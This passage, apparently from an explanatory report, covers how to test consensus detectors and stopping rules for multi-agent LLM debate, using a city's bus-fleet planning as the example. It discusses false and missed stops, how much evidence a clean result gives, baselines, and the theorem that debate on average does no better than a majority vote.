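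| Added condition | "The city should convert 65% of the fleet by 2030 if the grid connection is upgraded" | Same | Different |
| Agreeable tone, different number | "I fully agree. The city should convert 15% of the fleet by 2030" | Different | Different |

The program then runs every pair again with the two claims in reverse order, which shouldn't change the verdict. A person should check the altered claims, especially the paraphrases, because a model asked to reword a claim may change its meaning.

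Results should be reported separately for each kind of change, because in a test with equal numbers of all six, a detector that never notices negation could still score 83%. The scores also don't show how often the detector would be wrong in real debates, where disagreements are often less obvious than a missing "not" and some of these changes may hardly ever occur.

Published tests can provide examples, but each tends to cover only one kind of change. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, for instance, covers only numbers. A test like that can rule out a comparison method for the bus debate, but it doesn't show whether a method that passes will detect a condition about the grid.

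### Replaying every rule on the same debates

Running new debates for each stopping rule would make it hard to separate the rule's effect from randomness in the agents' answers. Shrivastava avoided this by generating each question's drafts once, up to the maximum number of rounds, and then checking where each rule would have stopped on those same drafts. Shrivastava set the thresholds on 20 questions and ran the final test on 60 others. The city should also split its debates by question, because putting rounds from one debate in both sets would make the test too easy.

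The stored debates need to continue past the first agreement, because some agreements don't last. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) reports on 651 debates about whether a text was relevant to a search, which continued after reaching consensus in the first round. In round 2, 96% were still in consensus, and that share stayed about as high through round 5. Agreement was less stable in *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), where a single round of standard debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2%.

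To save money, Shrivastava had the judge score each distinct draft once and reused the score. But the comparison must count all the judge calls each rule would make in use. Suppose a rule for three agents has a judge compare all three pairs in both orders after every round. If it stops after round 2, it has used six agent calls and 12 judge calls, for a total of 18, while running all five rounds without a judge takes 15. Judge calls are usually shorter, so the city should compare tokens or prices too. Calls made only to measure the quality of the final answers don't count against any rule.

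Reusing verdicts also hides how much the judge's verdicts vary, so the city should have the judge assess some rounds several times. Replay works only for rules that do nothing except decide when to stop. If a program asks the agents about the grid upgrade in round 3, their later answers may change, and the city has to run those debates again.

### Counting false stops and missed stops

The city should report false stops and missed stops separately from the accuracy of the answers. A debate can stop while the agents still disagree and return the right answer because the majority happened to be right. It can also stop correctly when all the agents agree on a wrong answer. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes questions on which agents disagree at first and measures separately how often the agents reach consensus and how often that consensus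 is right. It identifies consensus by matching option letters, so a prose debate needs a third figure for the detector's mistakes.

A detector with good error rates can still be wrong about many of its stops. Suppose 20% of rounds are settled, and the detector catches 90% of those but also fires on 10% of the unsettled ones. Then

$$P(\text{settled}\mid\text{detector fires}) = \frac{0.20\times0.90}{0.20\times0.90+0.80\times0.10} \approx 69\%.$$

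In 1,000 rounds, the detector fires correctly on 180 and wrongly on 80. The result depends heavily on how many rounds are settled:

| Rounds that are settled | Share of the detector's stops that are right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% |

A detector tested on easy questions may look much more trustworthy than it will be in harder debates. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the agents gave the same answer to 53% of the questions before any debate, and a rule that stopped at the first consensus ended debates after an average of 1.4 to 1.8 rounds, depending on the subject. Agents that write bus plans will probably take longer to agree.

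These calculations treat each round separately. Since the first positive verdict can end a debate, the city should also report the share of whole debates that end in a false stop. For missed stops, a useful figure is the number of rounds the program continued after the agents had settled. A rule that waits for a second positive verdict always misses the first settled round, but fewer false stops may justify a one-round delay.

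#### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the detector makes no false stops in 100 unsettled cases. If the cases are independent and the true rate of false stops is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 3%. At 95% confidence, the city can rule out rates above 3%, but not a rate of 2%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 independent cases with no false stops.

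But 100 rounds from 20 debates aren't 100 independent cases, because a judge tends to repeat its verdict when the agents repeat their answers. At worst, the city has only 20 independent cases, and finding no false stops among them is compatible with a false-stop rate of up to 14%. Agents in the same round aren't independent either, because they share a prompt and a question, as *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) points out. Qian collected 900 replies from each two-agent debate set-up, but treats the 50 questions as the independent samples. The city should likewise calculate its margins of error by resampling whole questions, and spend its labelling budget on more questions before more rounds.

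### What a stopping rule has to beat

The least expensive baseline is one round followed by a vote. A stopping rule that can't improve on this isn't worth paying for.

The second baseline is a small fixed number of rounds. *When Order Matters* (2026) chose this number with a pilot on 50 hard science questions. Unanimity and accuracy both rose for the first few rounds and had largely levelled off by round 4, so the study used four. A city that runs such a pilot gets a good stopping rule without a detector. An adaptive rule that averages 2.4 rounds should be compared with fixed limits of two and three rounds, not only with a ten-round debate.

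Having each agent reconsider its answer alone is also worth trying. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debates among ten copies of a small model used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as such self-correction but were no more accurate.

The last baseline uses hindsight and has two versions. One stops at the first round that people labelled as settled, as a perfect detector would. The other picks the round with the best answer. If the second scores much higher than the first, a better detector won't close the gap, because the problem is choosing between answers. Part of the gap may also be due to luck, as it probably was in Shrivastava's test.

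### Does debate add anything to a vote?

The one-round vote is surprisingly hard to beat. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared it with nine versions of debate, each using five copies of one model. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions, and on six when excluding the arithmetic set. The averages without arithmetic are calculated from the published results.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | Without arithmetic | Llama 3.1-8B, all seven | Without arithmetic |
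|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate version with the best overall score got 76%. The two were level on the other questions. Although picking the best of nine versions favours debate, that version did not clearly beat the vote on either model.

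Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Each agent has a belief about every possible answer, stored as a set of weights, and it gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When it reads the other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. Let $S$ be the agent's total weight before round $t$, $p_{t-1}$ the share on the correct answer, $m$ the number of answers it reads (including its own) and $c_t$ the number of those that are correct. Its new belief in the correct answer is

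$$p_t = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + c_t}{S+m}.$$

If the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of $c_t$ is $m\,p_{t-1}$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1}.$$

A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale. For example, suppose an agent with a total weight of 5 and a 60% belief in the right answer reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. If three are right, its belief stays at 60%. If all five are, it rises to 80%, and if only one is, it falls to 40%. Debate can therefore raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer on a given question, but the average change is zero. The agents' average accuracy in the experiments also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

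#### What the result assumes

In the model, each answer counts once, however good the argument for it, which leaves out the main reason for having a debate. The model also assumes a fixed list of answers and agents that are, on average, equally likely to be right. Choi and colleagues extend the result to agents that differ, using a measure for the whole group, but their experiments with varied agents used copies of one language model with different personas. In those experiments, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote 82.4%, while the vote scored higher on maths.

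Most replies to the theorem accept it but change its assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the right answer rises on average if confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight. More varied first answers can also help, because they are more likely to include a correct one. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents also critique what they read, and belief in the right answer rises if training makes those critiques favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote, under assumptions that include a correct answer being present at the start.

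The experiments also suggest that the result depends on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate gave a small Qwen2.5 model little advantage over voting, but a newer Qwen3 model improved steadily over the rounds. The theorem is best read as a default assumption that debate won't improve accuracy unless the agents can recognise a better answer when they read one. The city can test this assumption by comparing its stored first answers with the later ones.

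The evidence on prose answers is limited. Choi and colleagues tried one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and found little change over three rounds. Summaries don't come in matching options, so they couldn't compare debate with a vote and reported the best agent in each round instead. They suggest grouping answers by meaning, but didn't test it. The bus plans don't come in matching options either. Even if the city drops debate and takes a vote on the first answers, a program must decide which plans make the same recommendation, so the city still needs the labelled rounds and the altered pairs to test that program.
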